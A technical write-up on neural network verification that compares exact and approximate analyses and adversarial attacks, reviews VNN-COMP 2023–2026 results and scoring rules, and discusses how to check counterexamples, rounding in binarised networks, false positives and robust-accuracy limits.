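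Ivashchenko and colleagues point out that a depth-first search, which follows one star set through all the layers before turning to the next, needs less memory and can stop at the first violation if one counterexample is enough. Their own implementation goes layer by layer so that it can also handle convolutional networks. The complete set of counterexamples may be hard to use, because with thousands of inputs even computing the volume of a single piece is difficult. If the inputs can take only a limited number of values, however, the violations can be counted with tools based on binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs that represent true-or-false functions.

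### The VGG19 example

Tran and colleagues provide an example in which the exact analysis found a violation and the approximate one did not. They started with a photograph of a bell pepper and an altered version that fooled the network, which they generated with DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change. They then asked whether the large image classifiers VGG16 and VGG19 still recognised the pepper after a certain percentage of this change:

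x = original + (l + δ) · (altered − original),  0 ≤ δ ≤ δₘₐₓ

Here l is the percentage, and δₘₐₓ is 10⁻⁷ or 2 × 10⁻⁷. The allowed images therefore form a very short line segment rather than a ball.

VGG16 was robust at all six percentages, from 50% to 98.999%. Both analyses also proved VGG19 robust up to 97% of the change. At 98% and 98.999%, the exact analysis reported a violation and constructed a set of counterexamples, including an image that VGG19 classifies as a strawberry. The approximate analysis returned "unknown" for all four of these questions.

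| Share of the change | δₘₐₓ | Exact analysis of VGG19 | Approximate analysis of VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 10⁻⁷ | Robust, 77 s | Robust, 64 s |
| 97% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Robust, 122 s | Robust, 107 s |
| 98% | 10⁻⁷ | Violated, 68 s | Unknown, 64 s |
| 98% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Violated, 205 s | Unknown, 107 s |
| 98.999% | 10⁻⁷ | Violated, 72 s | Unknown, 68 s |
| 98.999% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Violated, 107 s | Unknown, 101 s |

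The example is weak evidence that finding this violation required exact analysis. The segment is so short that VGG19 almost certainly gives the same label to every image on it, so running the network once on any of them would probably have produced a counterexample. The attack had already found a misclassified image at 100% of the change.

The short segment also made the exact analysis practical for such a large network. Even so, on one of the easier questions, at 50% of the change, the exact analysis took 1,770 seconds to prove what the approximate analysis proved in 197 seconds.

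### Attacks and exact search in the 2026 competition

In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple, which never branches, came much closer to the winner, α,β-CROWN, in violations found (1,007 against 1,182) than in proofs (544 against 1,982).

A fairer comparison covers only the 16 benchmarks for which Ladner and colleagues list results for SuperSimple. On those, α,β-CROWN found 1,087 violations and proved 1,607 properties. SuperSimple found 93% as many violations but proved only 34% as many properties.

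Much of the similarity in violation counts comes from the sentence classification benchmark, which contributes 662 violations to each tool's total. Without it, SuperSimple found 345 violations and α,β-CROWN found 425, so SuperSimple's count drops to 81% of α,β-CROWN's. The share for proofs hardly changes, at 32%.

| Benchmark | Violations, SuperSimple | Violations, α,β-CROWN | Proofs, SuperSimple | Proofs, α,β-CROWN |
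|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 662 | 662 | 161 | 418 |
| Image classification (CORA) | 126 | 127 | 21 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 35 | 38 | 0 | 139 |
| Networks trained for provable robustness | 11 | 11 | 0 | 27 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 38 | 47 | 54 | 139 |
| Power grid | 0 | 6 | 17 | 62 |
| Encoded logic formulas | 34 | 50 | 31 | 50 |
| SoundnessBench | 0 | 45 | 11 | 14 |

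On the image classifiers in the first half of the table, the attack found nearly all the violations that the winner found. Across the 16 benchmarks, SuperSimple found 80 fewer violations than the winner, and two artificial benchmarks account for 61 of these: SoundnessBench, which has planted counterexamples, and the networks that encode logic formulas. The formula networks are difficult to attack because a violation requires every input to be almost exactly 0 or 1, in the right combination. SuperSimple also received 14 penalties there for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

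The way benchmark designers choose their questions can raise or lower these counts. For CIFAR-100, they kept a small proportion of images with known adversarial examples, about 18%, so that the benchmark could expose unsound tools. They probably found those examples with an attack, which would help explain why SuperSimple's attack found them too.

The vision-transformer benchmark, by contrast, excludes every image for which PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, and no tool found a violation in the remaining 200 questions. The power-grid benchmark, which concerns networks that predict how electricity flows through a grid, is more informative. Its designers adjusted the questions until a simple PGD attack no longer succeeded, so SuperSimple found no violations, but α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each found six.

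Branching may not account for every violation that α,β-CROWN found and SuperSimple missed, because the two tools may also differ in the strength of their attacks. In one aircraft question that SuperSimple could not answer, α,β-CROWN returned a counterexample after 0.47 seconds, while ACT, a branch-and-bound tool from the University of New South Wales, needed 76 seconds. An answer within half a second may well come from a better attack or from the first few cases. SobolBox, which does not branch either, found 42 of the 47 known violations in this benchmark, four more than SuperSimple. The published results record the time and the verdict but not the stage that produced the counterexample.

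An exact tool may still find few counterexamples within a time limit. On the CORA image classifiers, the exact star-set tool nnenum found one violation, while SuperSimple found 126. On malware classification, nnenum found 8 and SuperSimple found 29. An exact method that divides the ball into regions may run out of time while searching regions without violations, whereas an attack moves directly towards lower margins, which is a good reason to run an attack before the exact method.

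Even the winner, α,β-CROWN, misses some counterexamples. On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 38, so α,β-CROWN timed out on at least one instance that had a counterexample. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39, but the α,β-CROWN team designed that benchmark and knew what kind of counterexample to expect.

### Missed violations in binarised networks

Attacks seem to miss more in binarised networks, where the true gradient is useless. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), which introduced the SAT-based tool EEVBNN, gives the results of PGD and of exact verification for the same CIFAR-10 classifiers. The following percentages refer to all test images, at the smallest of three test radii:

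| Training radius | Correct without changes | Still correct after the attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 46.6% | 33.7% | 26.1% |
| 8/255 | 37.8% | 33.9% | 32.2% |

The first network classified 20.5% of all images correctly but not robustly. The attack found counterexamples for only 12.9% of all images, so it missed more than a third of these violations. Over both networks and all three radii, it missed between 16% and 37% of them.

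Such gaps can distort comparisons between networks. The two classifiers appear almost equally robust to the attack at this radius, but exact verification shows that the second is more robust by six percentage points, although it classifies fewer unaltered images correctly.

The 50 random candidates of Ivashchenko and colleagues can be compared with exact star sets in the same way. On their four larger MNIST networks, the exact analysis found 169 violations and the approximate analysis with sampling found 152. Almost all the missed ones occurred at small radii:

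| Radius | Violations found by exact star sets | Violations found by approximate star sets and sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 25 | 11 |
| 3 to 15 | 144 | 141 |

A larger ball is likely to contain a greater share of counterexamples, so a few random images are enough to find one. In a small ball that barely reaches the wrong class, the share may be tiny, as it is in the two-neuron network with the constant 1.99. Counterexamples in such a ball also mark the limit of robustness most precisely.

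Sampling did much worse on the convolutional networks from the EEVBNN paper. Across four sets of 500 MNIST questions, with radii of 0.1 and 0.3, EEVBNN found 419 violations, while sampling with approximate star sets found 81. Sampling missed most of the violations at both radii.

The number of violations found on the traffic-sign benchmark depended heavily on the tool: α,β-CROWN found 36, Vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT found one. No other tool appears in the results, although SuperSimple, NNV, n2v and NeuralSAT are also listed as entrants. The missing tools may have been unable to process the sign function, so their absence doesn't necessarily mean that their searches failed.

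### Distance from the original image

Any counterexample in the ball disproves robustness, so a verifier does not need to find the nearest one. CROWN's linear lower bound reaches its minimum at a corner of the ball, so a candidate from this bound typically changes every pixel by the full ε. PGD also tends to push pixels to the ends of their ranges. A counterexample found by branching must satisfy the constraints of its branch, which may place it further inside the ball.

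Repeating the question with different radii narrows down the distance to the nearest counterexample, as it does for the maximal safe radius. For the two-neuron network with the constant 1.8, the methods give these limits:

| Method | Limit on the distance |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Robust for every ε below 0.45 |
| Triangle relaxation | Robust for every ε below 0.6 |
| Exact search | Nearest counterexample at exactly 0.9 |
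| Attack in the ball with ε = 1 | Counterexample at 1 |

The attack returns (1, 0). Moving this point back towards the centre until it barely violates the property gives (0.9, 0), the counterexample closest to the centre. In a larger network, a closer counterexample may exist in another direction, and an attack cannot rule this out.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, compared approximate and exact radii on a small MNIST network with three hidden layers of 30 nodes. For each of 600 images, they used binary search to find the largest radius at which the verifier ERAN could prove robustness, once in its exact mode and once in its approximate mode. The search was precise to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Excluding zeros, the approximate radii were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones. If the exact radius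 is 0.05, for example, the approximate method might prove robustness only up to 0.022 and return "unknown" for radii between 0.022 and 0.05.

This range probably makes approximate methods look better than they are, because it leaves out the images for which they could prove nothing and the network was unusually small. Even on this network, each exact query took 11 seconds on average, compared with less than one second for an approximate query. On a convolutional network, Liu and colleagues could not obtain exact radii after several days of computation, so they could not tell how close the approximate radii were to them. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake compared several approximate methods with exact distances on MNIST networks and found a significant gap in every case, with larger gaps for deeper networks.

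*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an early experiment on ten MNIST images, with the nine wrong labels for each as targets. The experiment first used the Carlini–Wagner attack to search for the smallest change that produces each target label, then used Reluplex to search for the closest possible counterexample. Some Reluplex runs timed out, so the true minimum is unknown in those cases.

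*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) repeats this comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using several attacks and the mixed-integer programming tool MIPVerify. The distances found by the attacks were strongly linearly correlated with the exact distances for all datasets, architectures and training methods in the study. Combining more attacks improved the prediction of the exact distance, but with diminishing returns.

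A strong correlation means that attacks can be useful for ranking images by robustness, even if their distances differ from the exact ones. For example, an attack that overestimated every distance by 20% would have a perfect correlation. The correlation also means that a fitted line can correct an attack's typical error, but the corrected distance is only an estimate, because a particular image may have a much closer counterexample than the line predicts. The counterexamples are available as a dataset, UG100, which researchers can use to compare new attacks with the exact minimum.

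Counterexamples also differ in how deep they lie in the wrong class. Liu and colleagues measured this by computing approximate robustness radii around the counterexamples themselves, on the same small MNIST network. Such a radius indicates how much a counterexample can change while keeping its wrong label. They used ten images of each kind:

| Image | Average approximate radius |
|---|---|
| Correctly classified original | 0.0227 |
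| Counterexample from one gradient step of 0.1 | 0.0091 |
| Counterexample from one gradient step of 0.05 | 0.0066 |
| Counterexample from the Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.0020 |
| Counterexample from HopSkipJump, which sees only the network's decisions | 0.0009 |

The two attacks that look for the smallest change stop just beyond the boundary, while a single large step often goes well past it. A counterexample near the boundary gives a better estimate of the robustness radius, but a smaller change can undo the misclassification. Rounding pixel values to the 255 steps of an ordinary image file can change each one by up to 0.002, which is more than the average radius around the HopSkipJump counterexamples. The radii are only lower limits, so many of these images may keep their wrong label after rounding.

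Exact distances for whole sets of images allow a more detailed comparison of networks than a single radius does. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn study how the critical ε, the radius at which an image stops being robust, varies across a dataset. In related work on MNIST, Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences between the ten digits in most cases, and they were running the same kind of experiment on German traffic signs. For the traffic-sign networks in VNN-COMP, the 2026 results give only upper limits on the critical ε, because the tools found counterexamples but no proofs.

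## Checking a reported counterexample

The 36 counterexamples from α,β-CROWN are most of what the 2026 competition established about the traffic-sign networks. The questions to ask about each one, roughly in order of increasing effort, are:

1. Does every pixel value lie within its allowed range?
2. Does the network, run from its stored file, violate the property on this input?
3. Is the violation more than a tie or a rounding error?
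4. Does it survive conversion to a real image?
5. Would a person call the new label wrong?

A point is not a counterexample if it lies outside the range or if the network classifies it correctly. The later questions help a user decide how much a violation matters.

### Range and replay

The range check compares each number in the counterexample with its two bounds in the specification file. Rounding can make a counterexample fail even this test. Suppose the upper bound for a pixel is 0.1. The nearest 32-bit floating-point number is about 0.1000000015, so a tool that sets the pixel to its upper bound and writes out the stored value exceeds the bound. Attacks push many pixels to the ends of their ranges, which makes such errors likely. A tool can avoid them by moving each value slightly inwards before writing the file. Whole-number bounds, such as the 14 and 34 in the traffic-sign example,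 don't cause this problem because computers store them exactly.

The next step is to run the network on the input, preferably ignoring any scores that the tool reports. Ladner and colleagues found that some tools omitted these scores or gave values that differed from ONNX Runtime's, a program that runs networks stored in the ONNX format. The organisers therefore discard the reported scores and compute their own.

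Replaying a counterexample on one computer may give a different result from replaying it on another. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, and different hardware may use different orders. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, warns that a verifier may assume a different computing environment from the one used in production, and that an attacker can exploit the difference. For a classifier in a car, the replay therefore needs to run on the car's own hardware and software, especially if the manufacturer has converted the network to less precise numbers to save memory.

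The size of the margin helps distinguish a clear violation from a rounding error. If the margin is −0.5 in an ordinary ReLU network with scores of similar size, rounding is an unlikely explanation. If it is −0.000001, the calculation can be repeated with 64-bit numbers, whose rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller than those of 32-bit numbers. Continuing the attack may also produce a clearer violation. In the toy classifier with one pixel, the pixel value 0.1 gives only a tie, but a radius of 0.45 lets the attack continue to 0.05, where the margin is −0.05.

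### The 2026 competition rule

Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by no more than a small fixed tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In the toy classifier, the original pixel value is 0.5 and the margin reaches zero at 0.1. With ε = 0.3999995, the lowest allowed pixel value is 0.1000005, where the margin is still positive, so a verifier can correctly prove robustness. Another tool might return the pixel value 0.1, which is outside the range by only 0.0000005. With a tolerance of 0.000001, this counts as a valid counterexample, although it only disproves robustness for a slightly larger ball.

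Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 competition twice, once without a tolerance and once with a tolerance of 0.000001. In the regular track, the tolerance raised the number of incorrect results from 62 to 495, because 433 answers that had counted as proofs now conflicted with an accepted counterexample. It also made NNV and nnenum swap places in the ranking. Without the tolerance, the tools on both sides of these conflicts apparently kept their points, since each tool's number of accepted violations was the same in both scorings.

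Of the 433 proofs, 382 came from SobolBox, which infers "unsat" from samples, so many of those 382 may have been false. The other 51 came from NNV, CORA, NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

For 2026, the organisers separated the input from the output. They compare the input with the original specification, without any tolerance. They then run the network in ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, on the processor of whichever competition machine the tool's team had chosen, and allow an error of up to 0.0001 in the output conditions:

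| Input | Output in the reference run | Points | Can it refute another tool's proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the range | Violates the property exactly | 10 | Yes |
| Within the range | Violates it only within 0.0001 | 10 | No |
| Within the range | Does not violate it even within 0.0001 | −150 | No |
| Outside the range by any amount | Irrelevant | −150 | No |

The output tolerance protects tools from an unforeseeable penalty. A counterexample close to the boundary may be valid in exact arithmetic, or on the tool's own hardware, but narrowly fail in the reference run. Such a counterexample cannot be used to refute a proof, so a correct proof no longer loses points because of a rounding error.

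Two tools can still both earn points for contradictory answers. In the toy classifier with ε = 0.3999995, a tool that reports the pixel value 0.1000005 as a counterexample passes the input check. The margin at that value is 0.0000005, well within the output tolerance, so the tool gets 10 points. A tool that proves robustness also gets 10 points.

In a 2026 benchmark on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 questions, with 34 proofs and 16 violations. Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 violations, and none of the three tools received a penalty. The organisers therefore accepted at least one property as both proved and violated, presumably because the counterexample passed only within the tolerance. The published totals count such counterexamples together with exact ones, so they may include a few borderline violations.

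Checking every counterexample with the same software makes the verdicts reproducible. But Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish whether a borderline counterexample is valid in general, because the reference run also rounds its results.

### Rounding at a sign activation

A tolerance of 0.0001 is useful if small rounding errors cause small errors in the output. This is usually true of ReLU networks. The output of a ReLU node never changes by more than its input does, although large weights can magnify an error from layer to layer. But even the smallest possible rounding error can make the output of a sign node jump from −1 to +1.

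The following node adds three numbers and subtracts a fourth:

z = p + q + r − t,  s = sign(z),  margin = 0.5 + s

Let p = 1, q = r = 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) and t = 1 + 2⁻²³. In exact arithmetic z is 0, so s is +1 and the margin is 1.5. A computer that uses 32-bit numbers cannot store 1 + 2⁻²⁴, because the next number it can store after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. It rounds the sum back to 1. The result then depends on which numbers it adds first:

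| Order of the calculation | z | s | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add q to p, then add r, then subtract t | −0.00000012 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Add q to r, then add p, then subtract t | 0 | +1 | 1.5 |

The two values of z differ by about one ten-millionth, but the margins differ by 2, which is 20,000 times the competition's tolerance. With a ReLU node instead of the sign node, the margin would be 0.5 in both cases.

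The tolerance gives no protection in the 30-pixel traffic-sign network because the network's class scores are even numbers. A margin is therefore either at most 0, which is an exact violation, or at least 2, which is far outside the tolerance. If rounding flips enough nodes to move the margin from 0 to 2, a tool that found a violation on its own hardware loses 150 points. This does not seem to have happened in 2026, since no tool was penalized on the traffic-sign benchmark.

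Using whole-number pixel values also avoids rounding altogether for this network. Its weights are all −1 or +1, so every sum is then a whole number, and 32-bit arithmetic is exact for whole numbers up to about 16.7 million, far above any sum in the network. Any two computers should then calculate the same class scores, provided they treat zero in the same way. The standard Sign operation in ONNX returns 0 for an input of zero, whereas the network's definition requires +1, so running the stored file also checks whether the conversion to ONNX handled this case correctly.

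If some pixel values are fractions, rounding can matter only at the first layer of sign nodes, because all later sums consist of −1s and +1s. A 3 × 3 filter over three colours, for example, adds 27 values of at most 255, with a total rounding error below 0.01. Checking that no such sum lies within 0.01 of zero therefore shows that rounding cannot change any of the signs. The two larger traffic-sign networks need more care because their batch normalisation uses real-valued parameters.

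### From pixel values to an image file

Rounding fractional pixel values to the nearest whole number turns a counterexample into an image that a file can store. If the bounds are whole numbers, the rounded image is still in the ball. For example, any value between 14 and 34 rounds to a whole number in that range. Clipping values below 0 or above 255 also keeps the image in the ball, because it moves them closer to the original values.

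Rounding the pixel values to whole numbers may change the image's label, so the network has to classify the rounded image. Rounding moves each value by up to 0.5. In a filter that adds 27 values, the sum can shift by up to 13.5, more than a thousand times the floating-point error, so many sign nodes may flip.

If the rounded image gets the correct label, the original counterexample still disproves the property as specified, but it doesn't show that the violation can occur in an actual image file. One can then try rounding some pixels the other way, or restart the attack with only whole-number pixel values. A successful image should be saved in a lossless format such as PNG, because JPEG compression changes pixel values and could undo the violation.

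Even then, the result is only an input to the classifier. The software in a car crops and resizes the camera image before classifying it, so an attacker who controls the image data needs a larger picture that shrinks to exactly these pixel values. Producing the same values by putting a physical sign in front of the camera is much harder.

### What the count of incorrect results contains

The competition report lists 1,135 incorrect results in the regular track of 2026. It would be easy to take this as the number of false proofs, but the count combines three kinds of failure: proofs that another tool refuted, counterexamples that failed the check, and reported violations without a counterexample. The results for individual benchmarks show where they occurred:

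| Tool | Incorrect results | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Sentence classification (661), 16 others (294) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classification (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classification (54), malware classification (2), aircraft collision avoidance (1), safety certificates for controllers (1) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Encoded logic formulas |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), aircraft collision avoidance (3) |
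| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | Encoded logic formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate accounts for 84% of the total. Its developer, David Shriver, says that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made them invalid. The results fit this explanation. The organisers accepted none of Agate's counterexamples, and its 661 penalties for sentence classification almost equal the 662 violations α,β-CROWN found there. These penalties left Agate with −97,530 points on that benchmark. If all 661 counterexamples had been valid, it would have scored 8,230, the same as SuperSimple.

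The bug cannot explain all of Agate's penalties, though. On three benchmarks, Agate received more penalties than the number of properties that could be violated. On one of them, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties, but Agate still received a penalty. Across the three, at least 14 of Agate's penalties concern properties that α,β-CROWN proved. If those proofs are correct, Agate had no real violation to report in these cases, regardless of how it wrote the file.

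The causes are less clear for NeuralSAT and nnenum. In the run-by-run results for nearly 190 of the sentence classification questions, these two tools received penalties only where other tools found a violation. In each case, the tool may have either reported a false proof or found the violation but returned a counterexample that failed the check.

A comparison with the previous year suggests that failed counterexamples accounted for many of NeuralSAT's penalties. In the 2025 report, NeuralSAT had only 5 incorrect results without the tolerance and 17 with it. Ladner and colleagues list the same version of its code as that report, so the program apparently stayed the same while the input check became stricter in 2026. This evidence is weak because the set of benchmarks also changed. The eight penalties on SoundnessBench may well be for false proofs, which that benchmark is designed to expose.

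The version of nnenum changed between the two years, so its increase from 0 to 58 incorrect results could come from new code, the stricter check or both. The competition report gives no reason for either tool's penalties, but the organisers have published every tool's result files, so it should be possible to tell false proofs from rejected counterexamples.

In a few cases, readers can identify the failure from the published tables. ACT's three penalties on the aircraft networks were for properties that other tools proved, so they must have been for invalid or missing counterexamples. The penalty count excludes any false proof that no other tool refuted.

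### Would a person call it an error?

A counterexample can pass every numerical check and still show an image for which the new label is reasonable. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), measured how often this happens with α,β-CROWN. They call a counterexample a false positive if a domain expert would accept the network's new label for the altered image. In one example, the network's label changes from 0 to 6 on a handwritten digit that looks like both. A false positive differs from a spurious counterexample because the network does give the new label.

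The experiment used three networks and 1,000 random images for each of two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. α,β-CROWN found 5,551 counterexamples, too many for the team to inspect individually. The researchers therefore replaced the expert with an ensemble of other neural networks, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. A label counted as acceptable if at least three of the nine, or four of the 13, predicted it. If no label met this threshold, the researchers lowered it.

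| Network | ε | Counterexamples | False positives according to the ensemble | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.03 | 695 | 48 | 6.9% |
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.05 | 881 | 49 | 5.6% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.03 | 340 | 30 | 8.8% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.05 | 584 | 33 | 5.7% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.03 | 313 | 16 | 5.1% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.05 | 507 | 14 | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, base | 0.03 | 615 | 12 | 2.0% |
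| CIFAR-10, deep | 0.03 | 691 | 18 | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 0.03 | 925 | 45 | 4.9% |

The paper gives overall false positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but these match only the results for the first network of each dataset at ε = 0.03. Across all networks and radii, the ensemble identified 190 of 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) as false positives.

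The ensemble is an imperfect substitute for a person. Its members are image classifiers too, and an altered image that fools one network often fools others, which can make a wrong label look acceptable. To measure such errors, the team manually checked all the counterexamples for the first network of each dataset at ε = 0.03:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the ensemble | 48 | 12 |
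| Of these, real errors according to the manual check | 13 | 4 |
| Additional false positives found manually | 44 | 27 |
| False positives after the manual check | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

For MNIST, the paper gives a rate of 12.86% after the manual check, which does not match its counts. It also states that 88.63% of these counterexamples were real errors, which means 11.37% were not.

The ensemble recognised only 35 of the 79 false positives for MNIST and 8 of the 35 for CIFAR-10. If it performed similarly on the other networks, the overall rates of 5.7% and 3.4% are too low. But the manual judgements may be biased. Afzal and colleagues do not say how many people judged the images or whether they could see the network's classification. Someone who knows that the network classified an image as a 6 may be more likely to see a 6 in it.

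At ε = 0.03, each pixel changes by less than 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. A change this small is unlikely to turn a clear 0 into a convincing 6, so most of the false positives probably come from images that were already ambiguous. Deciding before verification which labels are acceptable for the original image could therefore avoid them.

The team tested a property of this kind. If the ensemble accepts both 1 and 7 for the original image, the network may give either label anywhere in the ball. A counterexample then needs a third class that scores at least as high as both:

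(Y₀ ≥ Y₁ and Y₀ ≥ Y₇) or (Y₂ ≥ Y₁ and Y₂ ≥ Y₇) or …

The list has eight alternatives, one for each of the other digits, and existing verifiers can process it without any changes to their methods.

With this property, α,β-CROWN found 682 counterexamples for the first MNIST network at ε = 0.03, down from 695. The manual check classed 22 of them (3.2%) as false positives. The verifier proved the property for 307 images, up only slightly from 294.

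A false positive does not mean that the network is robust on that image. When the verifier had to look for a different label, the number of images with a counterexample that the manual check accepted as a real error rose from 616 to 660. The verifier thus found a real error for at least 44 of the 79 images whose first counterexample was a false positive. Subtracting the false positives from the number of violations and counting those images as robust would therefore be a mistake.

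The property needs more care for traffic signs. In a blurred 30 × 30 image, a speed limit of 30 may look much like one of 80, and an ensemble might accept both labels. A verifier could then prove a classifier robust even if a small change makes it read a 30 sign as 80, an understandable mistake that could still cause an accident. Afzal and colleagues mention an alternative, affinity robustness, in which an expert specifies which sets of labels the network is allowed to confuse. For road signs, the expert could consider what the car would do with each label as well as how similar the signs look.

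## Reading traffic-sign results as a measure of robustness

Each verdict covers one image and one radius, so measuring a classifier's robustness requires combining the verdicts for many images. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly throughout the ball of a given radius around each image. A verifier typically leaves some images undecided, so its verdicts give a range for this share instead of an exact value.

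### Lower and upper limits

Suppose a verifier receives N questions, one for each image, all with the same radius. It proves P of them, finds counterexamples for V and leaves U open because of timeouts or "unknown" verdicts. Each open question could turn out either way, so

P/N ≤ share of robust images ≤ (P + U)/N

An approximate verifier without an attack can only raise the lower limit, and an attack can only bring down the upper one.

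The verdict counts that Afzal and colleagues published in their study of false positives show how much the open questions can matter. All the verdicts come from α,β-CROWN:

| Network | ε | Proved | Violated | Timeout | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.03 | 294 | 695 | 4 | 29.6% | 30.0% |
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.05 | 96 | 881 | 16 | 9.7% | 11.3% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.03 | 518 | 340 | 68 | 55.9% | 63.3% |
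| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.05 | 160 | 584 | 182 | 17.3% | 36.9% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.03 | 402 | 313 | 125 | 47.9% | 62.7% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.05 | 102 | 507 | 231 | 12.1% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, base | 0.03 | 14 | 615 | 38 | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 0.03 | 10 | 691 | 36 | 1.4% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 0.03 | 13 | 925 | 62 | 1.3% | 7.5% |

For the two-layer network at ε = 0.03, the range is so narrow that the verdicts nearly determine how robust the network is. But for the six-layer network at ε = 0.05, the upper limit is more than three times the lower one.

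At ε = 0.05, the four-layer network looks more robust than the six-layer network if a report gives only proofs (17.3% against 12.1%), but less robust if it gives only violations, because α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 63.1% of its images and 60.4% of the six-layer network's. A report therefore needs both limits. Here the two networks' ranges overlap, so the verdicts do not show which network is more robust.

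Leaving out the timeouts does not solve this problem. For the six-layer network at ε = 0.05, it would give 102 proofs out of 609 resolved questions, or 16.7%. This is a good estimate only if robust images are as common among the open questions as among the resolved ones. There is little reason to expect that, since the open questions were the hardest for α,β-CROWN.

Afzal and colleagues sampled 1,000 images per dataset, but the verdicts for the MNIST networks add up to only 993, 926 and 840. At ε = 0.05, the table puts the six-layer network just ahead of the two-layer one, whose upper limit is 11.3%. Counting the missing images as undecided raises that limit to 11.9% and widens the six-layer network's range to between 10.2% and 49.3%. The two ranges then overlap, so the ranking is no longer certain.

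These percentages also differ from robust accuracy because Afzal and colleagues compare the network's label for each altered image with its label for the original, even if that label is wrong. A stable wrong label therefore counts as robust. The upper limits still hold for robust accuracy, which cannot exceed the share of stable labels, but the lower limits may be too high.

Changing the property also shifts the range. When the team allowed every label that its ensemble of classifiers accepted for the original image, the range for the two-layer network at ε = 0.03 rose from 29.6%–30.0% to 30.9%–31.3%. This increase of about 1.3 percentage points is larger than the 0.4 points of uncertainty from the timeouts.

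A longer time limit narrows the range, though not always enough to rank two networks. Ladner and colleagues describe narrower and wider networks, trained for provable robustness, whose ranges overlap even with 1,000 seconds per image. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the range is 35.5% to 36.8% for the narrower network and 34.6% to 35.9% for the wider one. For TinyImageNet at ε = 1/255, the ranges are 27.8% to 30.2% and 28.4% to 32.4%, respectively.

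The limits describe only the tested images. Applying them to all images of the same kind adds a sampling error of roughly 2.8 percentage points in either direction at 95% confidence, for a share of about 30% and 993 random images. This error is much larger than the uncertainty from timeouts for the two-layer network at ε = 0.03, but much smaller for the six-layer network at ε = 0.05.

### The results from 2023 and 2026

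The traffic-sign benchmark contains 45 verification queries on three binarised networks. The two sets of results for 2023 rank different tools first. Postovan and Erașcu reported one set while the competition report was still a draft. The final scores are in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023).

| Tool | Violations, early results | Penalties, early results | Points, early results | Violations, final | Penalties, final | Points, final |
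|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 39 | 3 | −60 | 42 | 0 | 420 |
| Marabou | 18 | 1 | 30 | 19 | 0 | 190 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 1 | −80 | 8 | 0 | 80 |
| NeuralSAT | 31 | 4 | −290 | 0 | 35 | −5,250 |

In the early results, Marabou came first even though it was credited with fewer than half as many violations as α,β-CROWN, because each penalty deducted 150 points and each correct answer earned only 10. The final results put α,β-CROWN first. For every tool, violations and penalties add up to the same number in both versions, so the organisers apparently judged the same answers differently.

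Brix and colleagues give a likely reason. Some counterexample files had missing or incorrect network outputs, and the rules were unclear about how to handle them. The organisers decided to ignore the reported outputs, as they did in 2026. This probably cleared the five penalties of α,β-CROWN, Marabou and PyRAT. The final report includes an alternative ranking that penalises missing or incorrect outputs. In that ranking, α,β-CROWN's overall score is exactly 100 points lower, the amount it would lose if its traffic-sign score fell from the maximum to zero.

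NeuralSAT's result changed in the opposite direction, and the published explanation does not match the tables. A footnote attributes all 35 of NeuralSAT's penalties to wrongly parsed constraints in a different benchmark, on neural networks for computer systems. But that benchmark's table lists none for it, while the traffic-sign table lists 35. The footnote may name the wrong benchmark.

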